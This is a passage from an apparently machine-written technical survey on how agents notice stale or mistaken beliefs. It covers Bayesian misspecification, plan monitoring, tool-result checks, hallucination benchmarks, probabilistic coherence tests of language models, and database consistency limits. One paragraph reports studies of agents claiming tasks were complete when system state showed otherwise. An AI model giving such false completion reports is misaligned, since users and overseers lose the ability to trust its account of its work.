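Random particles work only if some position on the map explains the readings. If staff have rearranged the shelves, there may be no such position. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the general form of this problem. Bayesian methods commonly assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a probability above zero. An agent generally can't rely on this assumption because its world model always leaves things out.

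Bayesian updating still offers a guarantee about predictions without realizability. Measure an agent's loss as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to everything it went on to observe. Compared with any hypothesis h on its list, the agent's extra loss is at most

log(1 / prior probability of h)

If two hypotheses start out equally likely, the agent gives the observations at least half the probability that the better hypothesis gave them. But even the better hypothesis may be poor. Demski and Garrabrant write that in this case the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be wrong.

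The swinging is easy to reproduce. Suppose a supplier delivers on time half the time, but the agent considers only two possible on-time rates, 30% and 70%. Each on-time delivery multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each late one divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, the agent favours 70% by 69 to 1 when on-time deliveries are five ahead, and 30% by 69 to 1 when late ones are five ahead. Both situations keep recurring, so the agent keeps switching between confidence in 70% and confidence in 30%, and is wrong each time.

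The agent can find the problem by testing each hypothesis against the data. Comparing the hypotheses with each other won't reveal it, because the correction step rescales their probabilities to total 1 however badly they all fit. Over 100 deliveries, the 70% hypothesis predicts 70 on time, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The actual count will be around 50, more than four standard deviations away, and the 30% hypothesis misses by just as much. The agent then needs a new hypothesis, which the test does not supply.

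Using a finite set of guesses can cause a similar failure even when the map includes the true position. Thrun and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate sensor would make a standard particle filter fail, because no particle, or guess, would be at exactly the right position and an exact reading would rule out all of them. Their simple remedy is to set the filter to assume more sensor noise than there is, so that particles close to the true position are kept.

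### Surprise in learned world models

Many recent agents learn their world model from experience, usually as a neural network that predicts the next observation. *Worth Remembering* (2026) describes two ways to measure surprise in such a model. One is the prediction error, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities before and after the observation, which measures how much the observation changed the belief. The two measures can differ. For example, static on a camera image is hard to predict but gives the agent little reason to change its beliefs about the world.

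*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) found that prediction error could reveal both local changes, such as the failure of one actuator (a motor or similar moving part), and global ones, such as a change in gravity. The paper also cautions that a model error does not necessarily mean the agent is in danger or misbehaving. A system that raised an alarm at every mismatch would therefore flag many harmless ones.

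Agents with learned models face the same choice as the museum robot. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that treats the world model's surprise as a sign of noisy input and rejects that input. The paper reports that this made agents built on two very different world models, DreamerV3 and Cosmos, more stable. The method suits a robot with a failing camera, but if the world has changed, the surprising input is the evidence the agent needs to update its model.

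*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that stops learning when its training is complete and starts again when it detects a change. One signal of change is that predictions about the same state have failed on more than n visits in a row. The researchers tried several values and chose n = 2 as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. If a sound prediction fails by chance 5% of the time, and failures are independent, three failures in a row occur only once in 8,000 sequences of three visits. This signal can be slow to appear because the agent must be wrong three times, and it may rarely visit the state that has changed.

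### Checking what the rest of the plan needs

An agent with a plan can ignore many prediction errors, because they concern things that the plan doesn't depend on. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot system built on this idea. Its planner, STRIPS, represents each action by the conditions it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A second program, PLANEX, carries out the plan and monitors its progress.

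PLANEX stores the plan in a triangle table, which records the conditions each step needs and whether they come from the initial situation or from an earlier step. PLANEX can use the table to find which conditions must already hold at any point in the plan for the remaining steps to succeed. Fikes and colleagues call this set of conditions a kernel. It leaves out any conditions that the remaining steps will produce themselves.

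In one example, the robot is in room 1 and must fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. After every action, PLANEX works backwards from the goal and acts on the first kernel that is true:

| Conditions that hold | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|
| The box is in room 1 | Stops, because the goal is met |
| The robot and the box are both in room 2, which has a door to room 1 | Pushes the box through the door |
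| The robot is in room 1 and the box is in room 2, with a door between them | Goes through the door |
| None of these | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

If someone has already moved the box to room 1, the robot skips the rest of the plan. If the robot fails to get through the door, it tries again. Fikes and colleagues chose this method because making a new plan after every action would have taken too much computation.

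PLANEX can miss stale beliefs because it checks the conditions against its stored model of the world. If someone removes the box and the model still places it in room 2, the check passes. The kernel is still useful because it identifies which beliefs the agent needs to refresh before it continues. A shop agent about to promise a customer 20 bottles needs a new stock count, but it doesn't need to recheck the opening hours of the supplier's office.

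### Expected and actual tool results

Language-model agents also monitor their plans, at least in principle. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes monitoring as comparing actual outcomes with predicted ones and replanning when needed. However, the basic agent loop does not require a prediction. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes it as choosing the next action from the goal and the record of what the agent has done and observed. The agent may or may not notice that a result is odd. A developer can make the comparison explicit by having the agent write down what it expects before each tool call, so that ordinary code can check the result against it.

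Simpler monitors look for signs of trouble without predicting anything. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested one that stopped an agent from answering after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that appeared in none of its observations. The monitor stopped 186 tasks, 100 of which the agents got wrong when they ran without it. Since the agents got 70% of all tasks wrong, stopping 186 at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance. It took only about 7 millionths of a second per task.

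The number check can raise false alarms and miss stale values. If an agent correctly adds two prices, the check flags the total because it appears in no observation. If an agent repeats the 9:00 stock count at noon, the check passes it because "40" appears in an earlier observation. The monitor also cannot detect an invented result when the agent never called a tool, because it has no observation to compare.

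Agents also often treat an action as successful because they requested it. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that call outdated or invalid tools and wrongly assume that the call worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book, discusses a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The book observes that people make many checks on whether an action worked out of habit, but developers have to build these checks into agents.

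The usual design is a read-after-write check, in which the agent observes the world again after an action to confirm that the action had the expected effect. Suppose the shop agent orders 24 bottles and the supplier's system replies "request received", which shows only that the message arrived. The agent should open the list of orders and look for one with the right product, quantity and date. It should check the order itself instead of a total that other people can change. If it checks the stock count after a delivery, a sale of two bottles in the meantime will make a successful delivery look two bottles short.

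When an order the agent expects to see is missing from the order list, the agent again has to work out whether its prediction or the list is wrong. Suppose that 2% of orders fail without an error message, and that 5% of successful orders are missing at first because the list updates slowly. Out of 1,000 orders, 20 fail and 49 succeed but don't appear. If the agent reorders whenever an order is missing, it will buy the bottles twice in 49 of those 69 cases. It should wait for the list to update and read it again, or reorder with the same order number so that the supplier's system can recognise a duplicate. Even when the order appears, this confirms only that the supplier has recorded it, and the bottles may still not arrive.

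### Claims with no observation behind them

None of these tests can catch the unknown fault, in which the agent states something it never observed. To measure such errors, researchers need to know the true state of the world and what the agent has seen of it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) provides a framework for this, built on a reference world that fixes what is true. An output counts as a hallucination if any claim the user can observe in it is false in that world.

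*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this definition. Its environments are simple grid worlds with rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of software tasks on a Linux computer. In the software part, a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) worked on 110 tasks while the researchers recorded the computer's files. Other models then read the record of commands and outputs, up to 60,000 characters long, and answered 529 questions about the state of the computer. For some questions, the record did not contain enough information, so the right answer was "cannot determine".

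The best model, GPT-5.5, gave wrong answers to 0.9% of the questions about values visible in the record and 2.8% of those that required tracking values over time. On questions that could not be answered from the record, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 both had an error rate of 23.1%, compared with 39.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 73.1% for Kimi K2.6. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 did best on these questions with a high reasoning setting, but it did worse at the low, medium and highest settings than with no reasoning.

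Recognising missing information was much easier in the grid worlds, where GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.1% of such questions. The models struggled there to predict what would happen next. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect and 5.9% of those about memory. In one level, objects drifted down a river while a notice board showed their earlier positions. Models tended to repeat the outdated notice instead of working out where the objects were now. Even accurate notices could increase errors. On one set of questions about cause and effect, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was 28.4% without a notice board and 42.0% with a correct one.

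The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues allowed reasoning models 16,000 tokens to think (a token is a word or part of one) and limited the others to 256 tokens to answer. A language model also wrote the software questions and rated whether each had a clear answer, so some of the "errors" may be disputable. The gap between visible and missing information is harder to dismiss, because it appears within a single model working under the same limits.

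In most of these tests, the models read a record and could not make new observations. Liu and colleagues also had models answer questions while moving around the grid worlds, and compared this with giving them the same sequence of observations as text. Moving around often reduced errors for reasoning models, by up to 13.2%, especially on questions about cause and effect or missing information. But it could increase errors on questions about memory and on long tasks, where the models had to keep track of earlier observations while deciding where to go.

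## Testing beliefs against each other

An observation takes time, but an agent can compare its beliefs with one another at any moment. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, and logic and probability theory offer ways to measure how serious the conflict is.

### Contradictions and how to count them

A set of statements is inconsistent if they cannot all be true. In classical logic, an inconsistent set entails every statement. Suppose an agent's notes include both "the water is sold out" and "the water is not sold out". The first note entails that the water is sold out or the supplier is bankrupt, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. The second note rules out the first part, so the supplier must be bankrupt. The same two steps would prove any other statement, including that the supplier is not bankrupt.

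Language models don't apply the rules of logic this mechanically. A program that does can derive any statement from a single contradictory pair of notes, so one such pair is as damaging as a thousand. Logicians have therefore looked for finer measures of inconsistency, many of which use minimal inconsistent subsets. *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) defines such a subset as an inconsistent group of statements with no smaller inconsistent group inside it. In the five notes below, notes 1 and 2 form one such group, and notes 2, 3 and 4 form another.

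| Note | Conflicts that end if the agent deletes it | Shapley value | True at noon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 40 bottles in stock | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| 2. The water is sold out | 2 | 5/6 | No |
| 3. When the water is sold out, a sign hangs on the door | 1 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 4. No sign hangs on the door | 1 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 5. The shop closes at six | 0 | 0 | Yes |

*On the measure of conflicts* (2014) reviews the work of Hunter and Konieczny, who measure inconsistency by the number of these groups, which is two here. They also score a statement by how many conflicts end when the agent deletes it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost, divides each conflict equally among its members.

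Both scores give note 2 the largest share of the blame. Deleting it restores consistency, but the agent then believes it has 40 bottles when only 5 are left. The scores show which deletion would resolve the most conflicts, not which notes are true.

Inconsistency measures are also slow to compute. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) notes that even the basic ones require solving a satisfiability problem, and no known method does that quickly in every case. It also describes a measure that gives less weight to larger groups of conflicting statements, because a conflict that takes many statements to produce is less obvious.

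Some conflicts among many beliefs are harmless. If the agent holds 500 independent beliefs and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 0.7%. It should therefore also believe that at least one is false, which makes the set inconsistent even though each belief is well supported. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who stands by every sentence of a book but apologises in the preface for its errors. *Epistemic inconsistency and categorical coherence* discusses it as a reason to doubt that rational beliefs must be consistent. The inconsistency disappears if the agent records probabilities, because each belief can be 99% likely while the chance that all are true is 0.7%.

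### Betting against a set of probabilities

Probabilities can conflict too, and the classic way to show this is with bets. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the statement that more than 30 bottles remain and 0.5 to its negation, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if their statement is true. It would then pay $1.10 for both tickets. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses 10 cents however many bottles remain.

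A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against an agent exactly when no probability distribution fits the agent's stated probabilities.

The size of the loss is a poor measure of incoherence because it grows with the stakes. With $10 tickets, the agent would lose a dollar on the same beliefs. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) treats each bet as an investment and divides the sure loss by the amount invested. The agent puts in $1.10, so its rate of incoherence is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. The loss can also be divided by the amount the other party could lose, which is 40 cents on one ticket and 50 on the other. That rate is 0.10/0.90, or 11.1%. Their later paper, *Measures of incoherence* (2002), adds a neutral viewpoint.

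One can also divide the guaranteed profit by the total stake, which is $2 here, to get 5%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away from the agent's.

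An agent that never bets still has a reason to be coherent. De Finetti gave a parallel argument from squared errors, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extend to other ways of scoring forecasts in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. If an agent assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A, its mean squared error is 0.205 if A is true and 0.305 if A is false. The coherent probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 give slightly lower errors in both cases, 0.2025 and 0.3025.

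### Coherence with limited computation

No real agent can be fully coherent. A fully coherent agent would give probability 1 to everything that follows from what it is certain of, including the results of calculations it has not done. The shortest delivery route through 50 towns follows from the distances between them, but the agent may not have time to find it.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a standard for such a reasoner. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language and revises them as it computes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, explains that these probabilities act as market prices for shares that pay $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner meets the standard if, roughly, no trading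 strategy that a computer can run in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

This guarantees that the reasoner learns to predict patterns among logical statements, often long before it could check each one. Where it can find no pattern, it learns to use suitable frequencies as probabilities, such as 10% for the claim that some distant digit of π is 7. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) adds that the framework makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 even when no proof could settle the question.

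These guarantees are about the long run. The standard rules out unlimited profits but allows limited ones, so the probabilities may be incoherent on any particular day, and it sets no deadline for improvement. A shop agent also can't work out how many bottles customers have bought since 9:00 just by thinking longer. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence as a guide to the same kind of uncertainty, so that an agent could measure how much incoherence its unfinished calculations leave.

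### Consistency checks on language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the betting idea to models that predict world events. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked a model each question separately. They then compared the answers using ten checks. One check required the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1, and another required P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

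They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market that used the model's answers as prices. If the model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the measure is 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. The same error scores higher when a probability is near 0 or 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score 0.057. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the website questions and the conditional check on 41%.

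More consistent models tended to be more accurate. On the website questions, the correlation between the models' violations and their squared errors was 0.62 for all checks together and 0.92 for the conditional check. On the news questions, these correlations were 0.49 and 0.71. The negation check was less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

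They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with a program that asked it several related questions and replaced its answers with consistent ones. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program enforced, but did not reliably help on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. A forecaster can pass several checks without any knowledge of the subject. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check and the check that compares answers to reworded questions.

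Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's returns for a sample of stocks. They asked about 14 overlapping events, such as a return falling within a certain range, in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The higher figure is as inconsistent as giving a probability of 0.7 to both an event and its negation. The models' accuracy varied much less, but ranking them by accuracy gave largely the same order as ranking them by consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

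They then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made its answers less coherent, and the worst of them raised the profit about tenfold. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Asking about all 14 events at once removed almost all the incoherence. An agent that needs several related probabilities should therefore ask for them together, though this result comes from one model and one kind of question. It also shows coherence only within one conversation, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate conversations.

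*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on a harder check that involves a hidden cause. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that the supplier's drivers are on strike, a 10% chance of a delivery if they are, and a 90% chance if they are not. The overall chance of a delivery must then be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 74%. Potash measured inconsistency in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so if the model answers 80% when asked directly, the gap is 0.34.

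In these tests, the models had to work out the hidden cause from evidence such as an inspection log. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both averaged 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but much of Gemini's incoherence persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove it. Within each model, longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference.

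Large gaps were a useful warning of error. Each model's direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this difference is automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the gap did not show which answer to trust. When it was above 0.5, the answer built from the hidden cause was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

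### Whether beliefs change as the evidence requires

An agent's beliefs can be coherent at 9:00 and at noon even if it changed them in between for no good reason. Bayes' rule requires the log-odds of a belief to change by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose the agent gives a 26% chance that a supplier's price has changed, then receives a notice that is four times as likely if the price has changed as if it hasn't. The log-odds should rise by ln 4, or 1.39, which raises the probability to 58%. An agent that moves only to 40% has made less than half the required change in log-odds.

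*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies this test to models playing games by correlating the changes in their beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. A correlation measures whether the two sets of changes rise and fall together, so an agent that always made half the required change would still get a perfect score.

Another test needs no likelihoods. An agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after its next observation, a condition called the martingale property. For example, an agent at 60% might ask a colleague a question whose answer will move its estimate to either 90% or 40%. It must then give the move to 90% a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% is 60%. If it expected to end up higher on average, it should already have raised its estimate. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a 2024 finding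 by Falck and colleagues that language models violated this condition in controlled experiments.

A model's beliefs should also fit its choices. A model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds turns down an expected gain of 80 cents per dollar staked. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that such mismatches were much less common in the most capable models.

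### Whether the answers come from one model of the world

Rewording a question is a weak test of a model's beliefs. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o, *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that the model made the same mistakes however they phrased a prompt and whatever language they used. But its answers often disagreed when the researchers used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Asking a shop agent how many days the water will last is therefore a better test of its stock figure than asking for the figure again in other words.

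In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a systematic version of this idea for the Manhattan route models mentioned earlier, which they had trained on taxi rides. The models' next turn was legal almost every time, but a high score on legal moves can be weak evidence of an accurate world model. In one of the paper's examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

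The researchers therefore compared whole continuations of routes. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, and two that end at different intersections should differ in at least some. The models did poorly on these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

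*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, tested what a model had learned by giving it a new task. The researchers trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data used. The researchers concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb instead of Newton's laws.

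Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion about the taxi model. Using the internal activity of a version trained on random walks, they could reliably identify the current intersection for 99.6% of intersections. They also found representations of the streets between them. In their account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position, especially late in a long trip when the goal is still far away. Of 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, the model failed the continuation test on 94, yet its internal activity showed the correct intersection for both routes in every pair. When they reinforced the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of trips with detours that reached their goal rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

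The original conclusion looks stronger for models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the one they examined, and it completed no trips with detours. The continuation test detected a real fault in the random-walk model but could not show whether the fault was in the map or in the model's estimate of its own position. A shop agent's wrong stock figure is ambiguous in the same way, since it may come from a poor model of demand or from a good model applied to an old count.

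### What coherence is worth

Coherence checks are useful mainly because they need no observations or known outcomes, so researchers can apply them today to forecasts about 2028. They also find real errors, and models that pass more of them tend to be more accurate.

But coherence does not require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap when language models wrote world models of games as programs. Of 134 programs that passed the validity checks, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. (Some of the others may have been reasonable alternatives, since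 a game often allows more than one description.)

Coherence helps least with stale beliefs. Suppose one shop agent relies on its 9:00 reading and at noon gives a 95% chance that more than 30 bottles remain and a 5% chance that they don't. These probabilities are coherent, but if only five bottles are left, their mean squared error is 0.90. The agent that gave 0.6 and 0.5 is incoherent, but its error is only 0.305. Making its probabilities coherent would reduce the error to 0.3025, while counting the bottles would reduce it to zero. The conflict between its probabilities at least gives this agent a reason to count the bottles, which the first agent's probabilities do not.

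## How much inconsistency can be allowed

Counting the bottles corrects the agent's belief only briefly, because a customer may buy one while the agent is still recording the count. In practice, we need to decide how large an error the agent can accept and what it can safely do within that limit.

### Why some disagreement is unavoidable

An agent's belief is certain to match the present only if nothing changes between when the agent reads the data and when it uses it. A shop could guarantee this by stopping all sales while the agent reads, decides and acts. Databases do something similar when they lock a record, and everyone else who needs it has to wait. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) cites reports that an extra 100 milliseconds of delay reduced Amazon's sales by 1%, and that an extra 500 milliseconds reduced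 Google's search traffic by 20%.

Many databases offer only eventual consistency, which means that all copies of a value will agree at some point if the changes stop. Until then, a reading of 40 bottles in stock could be wrong by any amount. If the agent knows that the reading is wrong by at most five, it can accept an order for 20 bottles without checking again, because at least 35 are there.

### A limit on what a query may read

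Database designers worked out how to enforce such a limit in the 1990s. A transaction groups reads and writes that belong together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. The classic standard, serializability, lets transactions overlap in time but requires the same result as running them one after another in some order. Calton Pu and Avraham Leff relaxed this standard with epsilon-serializability, which lets a query read values that unfinished updates are still changing, as long as the resulting error stays within a set limit. Ramamritham and Pu (1995) defined the idea precisely in *A formal characterization of epsilon serializability*.

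In their example, a bank wants to know during business hours how many millions of dollars its checking accounts hold. Under serializability, the query and the customers' payments would interfere with each other, although most payments are far too small to affect the answer. The bank can instead give the query an import limit, the largest inconsistency it may take in. If the limit is $100,000 and the query returns $52.3 million, then running the same transactions one at a time, in some order, would have given between $52.2 million and $52.4 million. Each update also has an export limit, the largest inconsistency it may pass on to queries in progress. If both limits are zero, the transactions must be serializable.

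The database enforces the limit by keeping a running total for each query. Suppose the shop agent's query is allowed to be wrong by up to ten bottles. While it runs, the shop sells four bottles and receives a delivery of five. The database adds the sizes of these changes and gets nine. A sale of two more bottles would bring the total to eleven, so the database must delay either that sale or the query. The count has changed by only one bottle overall, but adding the sizes is quick and never understates the error.

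Ramamritham and Pu point out that the error in the answer also depends on what the query does with the data. If the counts of 20 products can each be off by up to two, their total can be off by up to 40, but the largest count can be off by only two. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the shop has 20 bottles, may simply be wrong.

Ramamritham and Pu restrict their analysis to queries that only read. They let updates read only finished data, so the records stay consistent. A shop agent usually reads and writes. If it reads a count that is off by five, subtracts a sale of two and writes the result back, the error enters the record, and no query's limit accounts for it. The agent can avoid this by asking the database to subtract two instead of giving it a new total.

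### Three limits for the shop agent

A designer may want to limit more than the size of an error. In 2000, Yu and Vahdat, in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Consistency Model for Replicated Services*, observed that designers of systems with several copies of the same data traditionally had to choose between strong consistency guarantees and none. They proposed three measures for the range in between: numerical error, order error and staleness. The designer also chooses the unit to measure, which the lecture slides *Consistency & Replication* call a conit. For the shop, this could be the stock of water or of everything.

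| Limit | What it restricts | Possible setting for the water | The 9:00 reading at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | How far the agent's count may be from a count that includes every change | 5 bottles | Off by 35 |
| Order error | How many changes the agent has applied before the system has settled their order | 1 reservation | None |
| Staleness | How long a change may be missing from the agent's count | 10 minutes | Missing for up to 3 hours |

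Order error matters when two requests compete. Suppose one customer asks the agent for the last five bottles while another asks for them at the till. The agent records its reservation at once, but the system may later establish that the request at the till came first. Until the system settles the sequence, the reservation is provisional, and the agent should not tell the customer that the purchase is final.

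An agent can satisfy one limit and break another. If someone bought 30 bottles a minute ago, the agent's count is within the ten-minute limit but off by 30. If the till failed to report a single sale yesterday, the count is off by only one but breaks the ten-minute limit, because the missing change is a day old.

The agent can limit staleness by rereading often enough, provided the record is up to date. To limit numerical error, it needs either the cooperation of whoever makes the changes or a maximum rate of change. If the count may be off by up to six bottles and the shop has two tills, each till can sell three bottles before it has to report. If the shop can never sell more than one bottle a minute and no delivery is due, a five-minute-old count is off by at most five.

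A stated limit also lets the shop keep working when a connection fails. A till that loses its connection can still sell its three bottles before it has to stop, while with a limit of zero it would have to stop at once. Yu and Vahdat studied this tradeoff between consistency and availability in *The Costs and Limits of Availability for Replicated Services*.

### Limits that usually hold

Some systems can only estimate the probability that a reading is current. Suppose a data store keeps N copies of each value. It reports a write as complete once W copies have confirmed it, and answers a read with the newest value among the first R replies. If R + W is greater than N, every read includes at least one copy with the latest completed write. Many operators choose smaller values of R and W because waiting for fewer copies is faster.

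If the store picks the copies at random, the chance that a read misses the latest write is

C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three copies and R = W = 1, this is 2/3. The chance of getting one of the last k versions is then 1 − (2/3)ᵏ, or 56% for the last two versions and 98% for the last ten.

These figures are pessimistic, because a real store keeps sending the write to the other copies after it has reported success. Bailis and colleagues therefore used delays from production systems to estimate how soon a write becomes visible. In one system, a read made 202 milliseconds after a write had a 99.9% chance of being consistent. Accepting this delay cut the combined read and write time at the 99.9th percentile from 230 to 43.3 milliseconds. In another system, replacing spinning disks with solid-state drives cut the wait for a 99.9% chance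 of consistency from 45.5 to 1.85 milliseconds.

For a language-model agent, these delays are usually negligible. Three hours is more than 50,000 times as long as 202 milliseconds, so a stricter database will not help an agent that reuses a three-hour-old count from its context window. The delays matter more for a read-after-write check, because a program may run it within milliseconds of the write, when it can miss a successful write. Nor can an agent tell from a probability whether a particular reading is stale. If it made 10,000 reads, each 202 milliseconds after a write, it should expect about ten to be stale.

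### Old values mixed with new ones

So far, each limit has applied to a single value. When several values change together, refreshing only some of them can produce a combination that never existed. Suppose that at 9:00 the storeroom holds 60 bottles and the shelf 40. At 10:00, staff move 30 bottles from the storeroom to the shelf:

| What the agent has read | Storeroom | Shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
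| Both at 9:00 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Shelf again at 10:05 | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Storeroom again at 10:05 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Both at 10:05 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the agent rereads only the shelf, half of its values are current instead of none, but it now counts 30 bottles that do not exist. Keeping both old readings would have been better for a decision that depends on the total. The refresh schedules discussed earlier can cause this problem because they set the time of each item's check separately. If a supplier revises five prices together, there are 32 ways to combine old and new prices, but the supplier only ever offered the all-old and all-new sets.

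Which is better depends on the decision. To tell a customer whether water is on the shelf, the agent needs the newest shelf count and can ignore the storeroom. *Multiversion Divergence Control of Time Fuzziness* describes a version of epsilon-serializability for real-time applications that prefer recent data and can tolerate limited inconsistency to get it. When the agent needs the total, it should reread both counts together, or at least store each count with the time it was read so that it can tell when they come from different times.

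Even a consistent snapshot can be unsafe if someone else is acting on the same one. The PostgreSQL database wiki describes a bank that lets customers withdraw up to the total in all their accounts. A customer with $500 in each of two accounts makes two $900 withdrawals at the same moment. Each transaction reads a snapshot showing $1,000 in total, so both can pass the check, leaving the customer $800 overdrawn. Although the snapshot was accurate when each transaction read it, the bank also has to ensure that the balances are still the same when it pays out, for example with a write that takes effect only if they have not changed.

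### From model error to loss

A limit on the agent's error is useful only if it also limits the harm from acting on that error. For errors in the agent's model of how the world changes, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced for agents that learn by exploring.

Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The number γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the most the agent can collect is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 100. Its model has the right rewards but slightly wrong transition probabilities. The lemma measures their error in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states:

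ε = the largest value of Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| over all states and actions

If a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.900 and the model's estimate is 0.905, the probabilities of an on-time and a late delivery are each off by 0.005, so ε is 0.01.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma in this form. For any fixed policy,

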